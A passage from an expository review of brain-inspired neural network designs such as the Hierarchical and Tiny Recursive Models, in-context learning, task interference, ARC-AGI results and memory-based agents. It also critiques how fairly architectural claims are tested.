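A network's learning rules determine how its weights change, while its architecture determines which parts connect to which and how often each part runs. Some researchers think the brain's architecture is what machines should copy, and several have built networks this way that perform well. These networks differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once, so a good score alone doesn't show that the brain-like architecture produced it.

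### Features proposed for general thought

Achterberg, Assem and colleagues (2023), in *Building Artificial Neural Circuits for Domain-General Cognition*, start from the Multiple Demand system, a set of brain regions that become highly active when a person works on a complex problem of any kind. Much of it lies in the frontal cortex. They pick out three features that set it apart from specialised regions, such as those for vision or language:

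- **Global recurrence.** Signals loop back over long distances, so abstract reasoning in the core can influence what a specialised region does, including how it interprets an image.
- **Communicability.** This is a measure of how much information two parts of a network can exchange. Specialised regions mostly exchange signals with their neighbours, while the core reaches much of the brain.
- **Short-term topological change.** Connections within the core change from moment to moment, so the same neurons can take on new roles in the middle of a problem.

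Achterberg and colleagues want designers to encourage these features during training rather than hard-wire them. One example they give of engineering in this direction is a model that joined a vision network to a language network through a series of bridge layers and beat earlier models on several benchmarks. They concede that attention, which lets a network process a whole sequence at once, can probably replace short local loops, and that in-context learning already works without changing any connections. They still believe that general thought will need global loops, and suspect that it may also need rapidly changing connections.

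The main argument for all three features is that the brain has them. Researchers have since examined recurrence more closely because of a small network that became famous in 2025.

### A slow module and a fast one

In June 2025 Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a network, HRM for short, that they based on differences in speed across the cortex. Higher areas of the cortex integrate information over long periods, and lower areas handle immediate detail. HRM accordingly has a slow high-level module, meant for abstract planning, and a fast low-level module, meant for detailed computation. Each is a four-layer transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, and each keeps a state, a large array of numbers that it updates as it works. On a Sudoku puzzle, one pass goes like this:

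1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle, its own previous state and the slow module's state.
2. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result.
3. Steps 1 and 2 repeat.
4. An output layer converts the slow state into a digit for every cell.

Both states then carry over into another pass, up to 16 in all. Each pass uses six module updates of four layers, so 16 passes amount to 384 layers of computation using the weights of eight layers. Wang and colleagues argue that alternating between the modules keeps this computation useful. An ordinary recurrent network soon settles into a fixed state, after which further steps change nothing. In HRM, each change to the slow state makes the fast module settle towards a new state.

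Training such a long loop normally requires backpropagation through time, which stores every intermediate state. Wang and colleagues instead send the error back only through the last update of each module. Suppose a single unit with state *z* updates to *wz* + *x*, with *w* = 0.5 and *x* = 1, so that it settles at *z* = 2. A small increase in *w* affects the result again at every update, so the true slope of the settled state with respect to *w* is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. The shortcut keeps only the first term, 2, which has the right sign but half the size. With *w* = 0.9, the unit settles at 10 and the shortcut gives a slope of 10, but the true slope is 100. The justification for the shortcut also assumes that the state has settled when the gradient is calculated.

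The shortcut saves memory, and Wang and colleagues consider it more biologically plausible, because each module needs only its most recent activity. Training also uses deep supervision, which compares the current answer with the correct one after every pass and updates the weights before the next.

HRM has 27 million weights and no pretraining. Wang and colleagues tested it on three kinds of puzzle, with about 1,000 training examples for each:

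- **Sudoku-Extreme**, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. HRM solved 55.0%.
- **Maze-Hard**, in which the network has to find the shortest path through a 30 by 30 maze. HRM solved 74.5%.
- **ARC-AGI**, puzzles in which two or three pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% on the first version and 5.0% on the harder second one, with two attempts per grid.

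An ordinary transformer of the same size scored zero on the Sudokus and mazes and 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1, where OpenAI's o3-mini, a much larger language model, reached 34.5%.

Wang and colleagues started with 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and made 1,000 altered copies of each, exchanging digits or rows in ways that keep the puzzle valid, so the network trained on about a million grids. The near-perfect Sudoku accuracy they claim comes from a version trained on the full set of 3.8 million puzzles.

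Wang and colleagues compared their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) with the mouse cortex using the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the activity along one direction. Activity spread equally over three directions scores 3. In the mouse, higher areas score about 2.25 times as high as lower ones. In the trained HRM, the slow state scored 90 and the fast state 30, while an untrained copy showed no difference. The resemblance came from training, but Wang and colleagues call this evidence "correlational" because they didn't test whether the network needs the difference between the two states.

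### The hierarchy against the loop

The paper spread quickly, and ARC Prize, which runs the ARC benchmark, decided to check it. Its August 2025 analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The first score is impressive for such a small network, but the team didn't regard the second as meaningful progress.

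The team then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of weights, and kept everything else, including the repeated passes. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

The repeated passes mattered much more. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one in use scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained with one. Wang and colleagues' transformer baseline had neither the hierarchy nor the repeated passes, so its poor scores could not show which of the two was responsible.

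In October 2025, Ge, Liao and Poggio (*Hierarchical Reasoning Models*) removed the slow module and gave the fast one eight layers instead of four. The simpler network performed as well as the original or slightly better, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

They also question how special the training shortcut is. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise a little at a time, already learn each step separately without sending errors back through the whole sequence. Avoiding backpropagation through time also does not make a network biologically plausible, because errors still have to travel backwards through the layers inside each module, which brings back the weight transport problem.

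### One tiny network

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), from Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, discards the biological account and explains the two states by their function. The slow state is the network's current answer in encoded form, which an output layer can turn into a filled-in Sudoku grid at any point. The fast state is a scratchpad. The paper's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network to update both. It revises the scratchpad six times, then the answer once, and runs this cycle three times per pass. Training sends the error back through the whole last cycle.

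Each row below shows the percentage of puzzles a network solved or, for ARC, the percentage of test grids. None of these networks were pretrained.

| Network | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no repeated passes | 27M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
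| TRM without attention | 5M to 19M | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

General models can do better on ARC, and the same paper lists a system built on xAI's Grok-4 at 79.6% on the first version. But TRM beat HRM on all four tests with about a quarter of the weights. To find out why, Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one feature of the Sudoku network at a time:

| Version of TRM | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Full design | 87.4 |
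| Separate networks for answer and scratchpad | 82.4 |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6 |
| One state | 71.9 |
| HRM's training shortcut | 56.5 |

The shortcut, which Wang and colleagues had defended on biological grounds, lowered the score by 31 points. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, found something similar with a different looped network on ARC-AGI-1. The network scored 22.5% when errors were sent back through only the last of its eight loops, 39.5% through the last five, and 36.3% through all eight. Some truncation helps, but truncating to a single loop is worse than not truncating at all.

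Two separate modules did slightly worse than one shared network, despite having twice the weights. Keeping two states, as HRM does, did help. Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation, which doesn't involve the cortex, is that a network with only one state has to store its answer and its intermediate reasoning in the same place.

### How much the repetition does

The loop itself improves performance, whether networks are matched on weights or on computation. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a four-layer transformer run eight times scored 40.0% on ARC-AGI-1, while a 32-layer transformer run once scored 23.8%. Both did the same amount of computation, but the looped network had an eighth of the weights. A four-layer transformer run once, with as many weights as the looped one, scored 5.1%.

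How much the repeated steps help in use depends on the puzzle. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) recorded one released TRM's answer after every step. It scored 38.25% after the first step, which was 94% of its final accuracy, and 40.50% after the fourth, and two more steps added nothing. Voting helped more than the later steps. The standard procedure gives the network 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and takes the most common answer, and without the vote the score fell from 40.0% to 29.25%.

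Training with the loop still improves even the first answer on ARC, as ARC Prize had found with HRM. But the small gain from extra passes there counts against the idea that the network reasons through many stages. Wang and colleagues reported that extra passes helped very little on ARC, where most solutions need only a few transformations, but a lot on Sudoku, where one wrong digit can force the solver to revise many others.

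Rodrigues and Kang (September 2026) examined how HRM works internally in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. They first compared it on Sudoku-Extreme with four simpler networks of about the same size. Two looped transformers with a single state, which repeatedly improve the same draft answer, solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 test puzzles, and the better one slightly outperformed HRM. A transformer that made only one pass never solved more than 0.4%. An older kind of recurrent network, which loops over the cells of the grid one after another instead of revising a draft, solved none.

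Next, while HRM worked on one Sudoku, they replaced one of its two states with the corresponding state from a different Sudoku. Replacing the slow state partway through cut the share of correct cells by about 61 percentage points and shifted the output towards the other puzzle's solution. Replacing the fast state lowered the share by about 2 points. So on Sudoku, the slow state holds the solution, roughly as its designers intended.

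On mazes the pattern largely reversed. Swapping in another maze's fast state from the fourth step onwards cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while swapping the slow state had little effect until the last step. The two states have separable roles, but those roles depend on the puzzle the model is trained on, and the module meant for planning doesn't always hold the plan. Rodrigues and Kang suggest that the hierarchy may be mainly useful to researchers, since two separate states are easier to experiment on than one.

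### Timescales without modules

The difference in speed might still matter even if the division into modules doesn't. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, tested a design with one state, one network and one loop. Each number *s* in the state follows the rule

*s* ← (1 − *a*)*s* + *a* · *o*

where *o* is the network's latest output and the rate *a* is different for each number. At the fast end, *a* is 1 and the state simply copies the latest output. At the slow end it is 1/49, so an output from 30 steps ago still has more than half the weight it had when it arrived. With a rate of 1/7, it would have about 1%. The network works with all the numbers but gives its answer from the slower half only.

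Glass and colleagues gave this network and TRM the same data, number of weights and amount of computation, and tuned both. Their network solved 92.1% of the Sudoku puzzles at its best, against 88.3% for TRM, and the two were about equal on mazes. Removing the averaging cut the score to 55.0%. Using the same rate everywhere gave 81.9%, and spreading the rates out gave 91.2%, so the range of timescales added about nine points.

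That is the best evidence in this series that an idea from HRM's biological rationale helps, though the mechanism that Glass and colleagues propose is less biological. Without the averaging, the network fitted over 99% of its training puzzles but did badly on new ones. Making it answer through slowly changing numbers seems to prevent this memorisation. Engineers had used recurrent networks with several timescales long before HRM. Wang and colleagues may have found a useful feature by looking to the brain, but it works without the cortical layout they built around it.

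### Modules named after brain regions

A language model can also supply the parts for a brain-like architecture. The planner in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) divides the work among modules and matches them to parts of the prefrontal cortex, which people need for planning:

| Module | Region with a similar role | Role of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | anterior cingulate cortex | detecting conflict |
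| Predictor, Evaluator | orbitofrontal cortex | predicting and valuing states |
| TaskDecomposer, Orchestrator | anterior prefrontal cortex | breaking up tasks and coordinating |

In a game with rules, for example, a monitor could reject an illegal move before the predictor works out where it would lead.

The planner did significantly better at multi-step planning in four domains than three other ways of using a language model. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. In tree of thought, the model explores several lines of reasoning and drops the weaker ones. These baselines are fairly demanding because debate and tree search also call the model many times for each problem.

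However, a result like this is better evidence for dividing up the work than for copying the prefrontal cortex. Chess programs had separate parts for generating moves and evaluating positions long before this planner existed, and an engineer who had never heard of the anterior cingulate cortex might well add an error-checking step. The match with anatomy is also loose, since two brain regions each correspond to two modules.

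Ablations can show which modules this planner relies on, but not whether it matters that the modules are divided as in the brain. To test that, researchers would need to compare the planner with one divided in another sensible way, such as into a module that proposes moves and another that criticises them, with the same number of model calls and equally careful instructions.

### What a fair test needs

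A fair test of a brain-like feature compares networks that differ only in that feature and receive the same computation and tuning effort. It is similarly unclear whether dendritic branches themselves helped networks resist forgetting, because the branches also added many weights.

A looped network uses each weight many times, so a network without the loop will have either more weights or less computation. A single baseline therefore can't always match it on both, and Gao and colleagues sensibly use a separate baseline for each.

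Training details can matter as much as architecture. Glass and colleagues found an error in TRM's maze training. The code made extra examples by rotating and reflecting each maze along with its solution. Many mazes have several equally short paths, so the rotated or reflected solution often differed from the one the test counted as correct. Fixing this raised TRM's score from the published 85.3% to 94.5%, a bigger gain than most architectural changes produced.

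Repeating a published experiment can give very different results. When Gao and colleagues reran HRM and TRM on Sudoku, HRM solved 63.9% and TRM 66.8%, so the 32-point gap in the original comparison shrank to 3. Two of Glass and colleagues' TRM runs differed only in their random starting point, yet they ended at 70.0% and 84.6%. A gap of a few points between single runs, such as the 5 points between TRM with one network and TRM with two, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

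None of the tests of HRM's hierarchy meets every condition, so it helps to check which side each imbalance favours:

| Comparison with HRM | What took the hierarchy's place | Imbalance | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | one-pass transformer | loop removed as well | HRM |
| ARC Prize | transformer with the same loop | less computation, no tuning | HRM |
| Ge and colleagues | fast module with eight layers | less than half the running time | HRM |
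| Rodrigues and Kang | looped transformers with one state | best training stage chosen on the test puzzles | the simpler networks |

ARC Prize and Ge and colleagues gave HRM an advantage in their comparisons, but it still won by little or not at all. This is stronger evidence against the hierarchy than a tie on equal terms would be. Rodrigues and Kang's result supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker on its own because their best baseline scored only 25.4% at a later stage of training.

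### A separate network for each kind of puzzle

Each of these networks handles one kind of problem. Researchers trained one copy of HRM on Sudoku, another on mazes and others on ARC. TRM also needs different designs for different problems, because the version without attention is the best at Sudoku but solves no mazes. High scores on three benchmarks therefore don't show that one network can switch between three kinds of problem.

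ARC is only an apparent exception. One network handles hundreds of tasks with different rules, but HRM and TRM don't work out the rule from the examples when they meet a puzzle, as a person would. They train in advance on each test task's examples, though not on the answers to its test grids, and learn a separate code for each task. In use, the network receives the new grid and the code. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM a blank or wrong code, its score fell from 40% to zero. ARC Prize found that HRM still scored 31%, down from 41%, when it trained only on the 400 tasks in the test and not on the 560 others, so most of its score came from training on the test tasks' own examples.

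The code works much like the cue in the shape-sorting network, which selects one of several rules already in the weights. This lets the network switch tasks within one family of puzzles. A new ARC task has no code, so these networks need more training before they can attempt it. No study in this series tested whether that training would damage performance on the old tasks.

Glass and colleagues come closest to a test across puzzles, having trained a single network on six types of pencil puzzle, including Sudoku and one about placing lamps to light a whole grid. Over the second half of training, it solved an average of 81% of the test puzzles, against 73% for TRM, and it was ahead on every type. However, all six types used grids of 10 by 10 cells, and the network trained on them in a mixture.

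This leaves Achterberg and colleagues' larger proposal mostly untested. Their global loops connect specialised systems, so that a conclusion reached in words can change how a person sees a picture. HRM and its successors loop within one small network whose only input is a grid. The prefrontal-style planner works in several domains, but it runs on a language model already trained on a wide range of text, so the planner's results can't show whether its modules contribute to the range of domains it can handle.

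## Adapting without changing the weights

HRM and TRM had to train on a puzzle's examples before they could attempt it. A large language model can read the examples and answer straight away. Its weights do not change, so whatever it learned from the examples must lie in its activity, the numbers that pass between its units as it works. This kind of learning cannot overwrite an old skill, because the skill is stored in the weights.

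### A learning rule inside fixed weights

Suppose one of two levers always pays out and the other never does. A network has one recurrent unit, whose activity *h* carries over from each choice to the next. It pulls the left lever when *h* is positive and the right lever otherwise. After each pull the activity changes by

*h* ← 0.8*h* + *a* · *r*

where *a* is +1 for left and −1 for right, and *r* is +1 for a payout and −1 for none. The network starts at *h* = 0 and pulls the right lever. If the left one is the good one, the pull fails, *a* · *r* is (−1)(−1) = 1, and *h* rises to 1, so the network changes to the left lever. Two successful pulls later *h* is 2.44. If the experimenter now swaps the levers, one failure lowers *h* to 0.95 and the next to −0.24, and the network changes over. It has learned which lever pays, then learned the opposite, and every weight is what it was at the start.

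The weight 0.8 determines how fast the network switches levers. After a long run on one lever, *h* approaches 5, and the network needs four failures before it switches. A smaller weight would make it switch sooner, but if the good lever sometimes gave no reward, the network would switch away from it too easily. Training on many lever problems would settle on a value that suits how often the levers swap and how reliably they give rewards. Slow changes to the weights during training can therefore shape a fast kind of learning that needs no further weight changes.

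### Two examples and a rule

In a language model, the input text does the work of *h*. Here is a short prompt about the coloured shapes:

```
large red → left
large blue → right
small red →
```

The two examples differ in colour but not in size, so the rule must depend on colour, and the answer is "left". If the examples were "large blue → left" and "small blue → right", the answer to the same last line would be "right". The examples provide the cue that the two-weight sorting network lacked.

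We can write each picture as (*s*, *c*), where *s* is +1 for large and −1 for small, and *c* is +1 for red and −1 for blue. "Left" is +1 and "right" is −1. To compare the new picture, (−1, 1), with an example, we multiply matching numbers and add the results. This gives a score of 0 with large red and −2 with large blue. We then multiply each score by that example's answer and add, which gives 0 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 2. The total is positive, so the picture goes left. With the two blue examples the total is −2, so it goes right.

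Attention, the central operation in a transformer, does something close to this when it compares the current word with earlier ones and combines information from them. The total is also proportional to the output of a two-weight network that starts with zero weights and takes one step of gradient descent on the examples. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues pointed out this equivalence in 2022 and found that small transformers trained on such problems behaved much as it predicts. Researchers still dispute whether large language models learn from examples in the same way.

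### The prefrontal proposal

In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that the prefrontal cortex learns the way the lever network does. In their account, dopamine slowly adjusts synapses in the prefrontal cortex and connected regions over many related problems. The adjusted circuit can then solve a new problem of the same kind through its activity alone. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

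Their model was a standard recurrent network that received its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. They trained it by reinforcement learning on many problems with different payoffs, and then froze the weights. Given a new pair of levers, the frozen network tried both and settled on the better one.

The proposal accounts for some earlier results. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, and changed the pair every few trials. After several hundred pairs, the monkeys usually chose correctly from the second trial on. Wang's network learned to do the same. The proposal also explains how dopamine neurons respond when experimenters swap which of two cues predicts juice. Once a monkey has seen the change in one cue, its neurons also respond differently to the other, although basic temporal-difference learning would update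 only the first cue.

These results came before the theory, so its ability to explain them is modest support. In 2023, Ryoma Hattori and colleagues tested the theory more directly by training mice to choose between two spouts as the more rewarding one kept switching. Blocking synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, stopped the mice from getting better at the task across sessions. In expert mice, blocking synaptic change there left trial-by-trial learning intact, but silencing the region impaired it. These findings match the theory's predictions, at least for one region and one type of problem.

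Wang's team chose the recurrence, the inputs and the related problems, but did not program the fast learning procedure, which emerged through training. They also trained the network with backpropagation, so its resemblance to a brain did not depend on a biologically plausible learning rule. In language models, the parallel was even less deliberate. Engineers introduced the transformer for translation, and OpenAI's GPT-3, trained only to predict the next word, made in-context learning famous in 2020. Documents often contain lists, tables and repeated formats, so a model predicts them better if it can pick up a pattern from the lines above.

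### Interference from the previous task

A model that learns from everything in its input can also learn from the wrong part of it. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, gave four models of that time six turns of conversation on one task, with correct answers filled in, and then a question from another task. When the final question was multiple-choice abstract algebra, accuracy changed by these percentages, relative to asking the question with no conversation before it:

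| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra as well | +16.2 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +32.9 |
| Summarising news | −10.4 | −7.6 | −19.3 | −22.6 |
| Judging film reviews | +1.8 | −9.2 | −13.1 | +12.2 |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1 | −7.6 | −12.3 | −8.5 |

Some of these changes, such as GPT-3.5's drop after news summaries, are smaller than their margins of error, but GPT-4's three drops all exceed theirs. Accuracy hardly changed when the final task was judging film reviews, which is easier, and the largest loss was 5.3%. Gupta and colleagues tried to predict which task switches would hurt performance. The length of the answers did not help, and how different the tasks were helped only weakly.

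*Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), a follow-up on models that also take images, compares a model's performance after a conversation about another task with its performance after one about the same task, instead of with no conversation. Suppose a model scores 70% with no history, 80% after examples of the same task and 68% after examples of another. The drop is about 3% by Gupta's measure and 15% by the newer one, most of which is the benefit the model would have gained from examples of the same task.

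Switching tasks also impairs people, but mostly by slowing them down, and practice reduces the effect. A model's earlier task stays in the input word for word until the conversation ends or the software removes it. The user can also eliminate the interference by opening a new conversation, whereas a person has no equivalent way to clear an earlier task from their brain.

Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to measure whether people can drop a rule. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number and are told only whether each choice is right or wrong. The rule changes without warning after a run of correct answers, and people with frontal lobe damage often go on using the old one. In 2025 Guangfu Hao, Frédéric Alexandre and Shan Yu gave the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models matched or beat typical human performance when they received the cards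 as text and reasoned step by step, but results depended heavily on whether the cards came as text or images and on how the prompt asked for an answer. The test is also decades old and widely described, so a model may recognise it and know that the rule will change, and a fairer test would need rules that are not in the model's training data.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's benchmarks are built for that purpose. Systems have since largely solved ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of coloured-grid puzzles, on which HRM scored 5%. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% on the hidden puzzles and that three other teams passed 85%.

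Competition systems can train briefly on each puzzle's examples, as many earlier entries did, so a high score alone does not show that the weights stayed fixed. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a different method. Copies of an open language model write small programs to transform the grids, test them, and pass them to another copy that reviews and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

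ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is closer to what an animal faces in an unfamiliar place. It puts the system in a simple turn-based game with no instructions and no stated goal. The system has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and plan. ARC Prize tested the games on people, who can solve all of them. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

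Much of the later improvement came from letting models keep more of their earlier work. A harness is the software that passes the game to a model and carries out its moves. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and a few notes but not the plan behind them. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how its researchers kept the reasoning in July and compressed old history instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output text, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

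ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. In the standard setup a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while a provider's adapter also preserves its reasoning between moves:

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
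| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal. The headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* gives the software too much credit, since keeping the reasoning had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3% five weeks before Astra reached 99.9%. But a 37-point gap between two runs of the same weights shows how much of this ability depends on what stays in working memory.

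On 96% of levels, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person tested. ARC Prize observed that the model turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. The action count excludes the computation the model does between moves, and a full run cost about $19,000. Still, ARC-AGI-3 was the clearest case in 2026 of a machine lacking an ability that ordinary people have, and that gap closed in about six months without new training on the test games.

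### Notes and retrieved memories

A context eventually fills up or ends. Agents, which are models that act in a loop and use tools such as a search engine or a command line, extend it with storage outside the model:

1. After a task, the agent writes down what happened or what it concluded.
2. The software saves the note in a file or a database.
3. When a new task starts, the software or the agent searches for notes that seem relevant.
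4. The notes it finds go into the input text, where the model can use them like any other example.

Only step 4 involves the kind of learning seen in the shape-sorting prompt, and the rest is record-keeping. Even so, *CLIN* (2023), an early agent of this type, improved with repeated attempts at a task and beat a previous agent by 23 points. It did simulated science experiments, such as growing a plant, and its notes also raised its first-attempt scores on new tasks by 13 points. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that long-running agents now adapt mostly in this way and seldom by updating weights.

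Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts for each game, and these files remain when its context fills up and restarts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a model that ran on a single graphics card. In the paper by Alexis Fox and colleagues that won first place in the 2026 competition, the model writes no notes and instead uses code to search a complete record of what it saw and did.

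An agent with external memory can still forget, in effect. Its old notes stay stored, but it can fail to find one, or find a newer note that contradicts it. Hu, Long and Wang argue in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (2026) that old and new experiences compete for limited room in the context, much as old and new tasks compete for weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off. An agent that saves everything learns quickly but buries good notes under duplicates and contradictions, while one that saves little may lack what it needs later.

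### Whether experience helps

An agent that does well late in a series of tasks may have learned from the earlier ones, or may simply be good at the tasks. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh every time:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

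In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews with cryptic column names, and loses points for every exploratory query. One part of the database stores prices in cents and the others in dollars. An agent that remembers these quirks needs one query where an agent without that experience may need three. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.1 out of 40 with experience and 8.2 without, a gain of 13.9 out of a possible 31.8, or 44%.

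The other tasks are fixing bugs in two code repositories, tracking radio transmitters, forecasting furniture sales, estimating survival in a fictional disease, and playing poker against opponents with fixed habits. Average gains across all six were much lower:

| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
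| Claude Code, which compresses old history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE, an evolving playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything beats dedicated memory systems. Their margins of error support a weaker claim, since Mem0 and Claude Code are level with keeping everything, while the playbook and GPT-5.4's notepad did worse. The sequences have between 12 and 120 items, short enough for much of the history to stay in view, which favours keeping everything. Most of the models now have successors, and the team did not test any method that changes weights.

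Memory sometimes hurt performance. With its notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds over 120 hands of poker, compared with 317 when it played each hand without memory of earlier ones. On sales forecasting, the same notepad gave it the largest gain of any system.

To see what kind of learning produced each gain, the team split it into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first item after the conditions change, when the agent has only its earlier experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on the items that follow, when it also has feedback on the new conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well. GPT-5.4 with the whole history showed almost no stability, so it did well only after seeing the new conditions. Stability here mostly measures transfer to something new, so it is not quite the same as an animal keeping an old skill.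 Only the poker task brings back earlier opponents.

The most telling results are the failures to revise beliefs, where agents changed their minds either too little or too readily. Halfway through the database task, the prices for electronics move to a new column while the old column stays in place, so the old query still runs and returns a plausible but outdated answer. Asawa and colleagues found that agents commonly stuck to early, mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong, as patients do in the card-sorting test. In sales forecasting, one agent changed its mind too readily. It forecast flat sales of about 230 a year for a bed frame because it thought it had guessed too high the year before. After its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it forecast growth of 16% a year, up to 580. In the disease task, an agent ignored useful evidence it had collected from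 earlier studies and gave the same estimate for 28 of 36 groups of patients.

Whether experience helps also depends on what the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of task sequence across coding, research and language reasoning. The controlled sequences are built so that later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, while the ordinary sequences carry no such guarantee. On the controlled sequences, memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new material. On the ordinary sequences and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse.

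*Continual-ARC* (2026) shows the same distinction more clearly. It compared agents running on Kimi K3.1 Pro that worked through ARC puzzles with memory against copies whose memory was wiped. Memory cut spending by 37% on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles the agent had seen before and by 13% on familiar ARC-AGI-3 games, but saved nothing on new ones.

### When the context ends

The usual objection to counting in-context learning as flexibility is that the learning doesn't last. A model that masters a game in an hour has to learn it again in the next conversation, whereas an animal that learned as much would still know it a week later. On this view, a language model is very good at switching among things it already knows, but doesn't learn in the sense that matters.

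Defenders reply that external memory keeps what the context loses, and for some kinds of knowledge they are right. For example, a written note that a database stores its prices in cents works as well as a change in synapses, and is more reliable. People rely on notebooks for the same reason. If the files count as part of the system, the system learns from one task to the next and keeps what it learned.

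Patients with damage like HM's can still learn a skill by practice but cannot store new events. A frozen model with a notebook has the opposite profile, since it can record any event exactly but does not improve with practice. It has to reread its notes every time, they take up room it could use for the problem, and they hold only what can be put into text. As Harlow's monkeys worked through pairs of objects, they got better at approaching pairs they had never seen. CLIN's gains on new tasks suggest that notes can pass on some of this kind of learning when the tasks share a world, but the agents in *Continual-ARC* showed no such gain.

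In Wang's theory, a slow process improves a fast one. In a deployed language model, the slow process stops when the model's makers freeze the weights, and only the fast one continues. Engineers could restart the slow process by training the model on its own notes, roughly as the sleep framework does with recent text. But training changes the weights, which again puts old skills at risk.

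## Many specialised systems or one general model

For decades engineers built a separate network for each task, and that approach produced the first systems that clearly beat experts at hard problems. General models are now competitive with these specialised systems on the same tasks, so researchers can test whether breadth makes a model worse at individual tasks, and whether what it learns in one field helps it in another.

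### What the specialists could and could not do

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. One neural network suggested moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search explored the promising sequences of moves. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and no network could play the other two.

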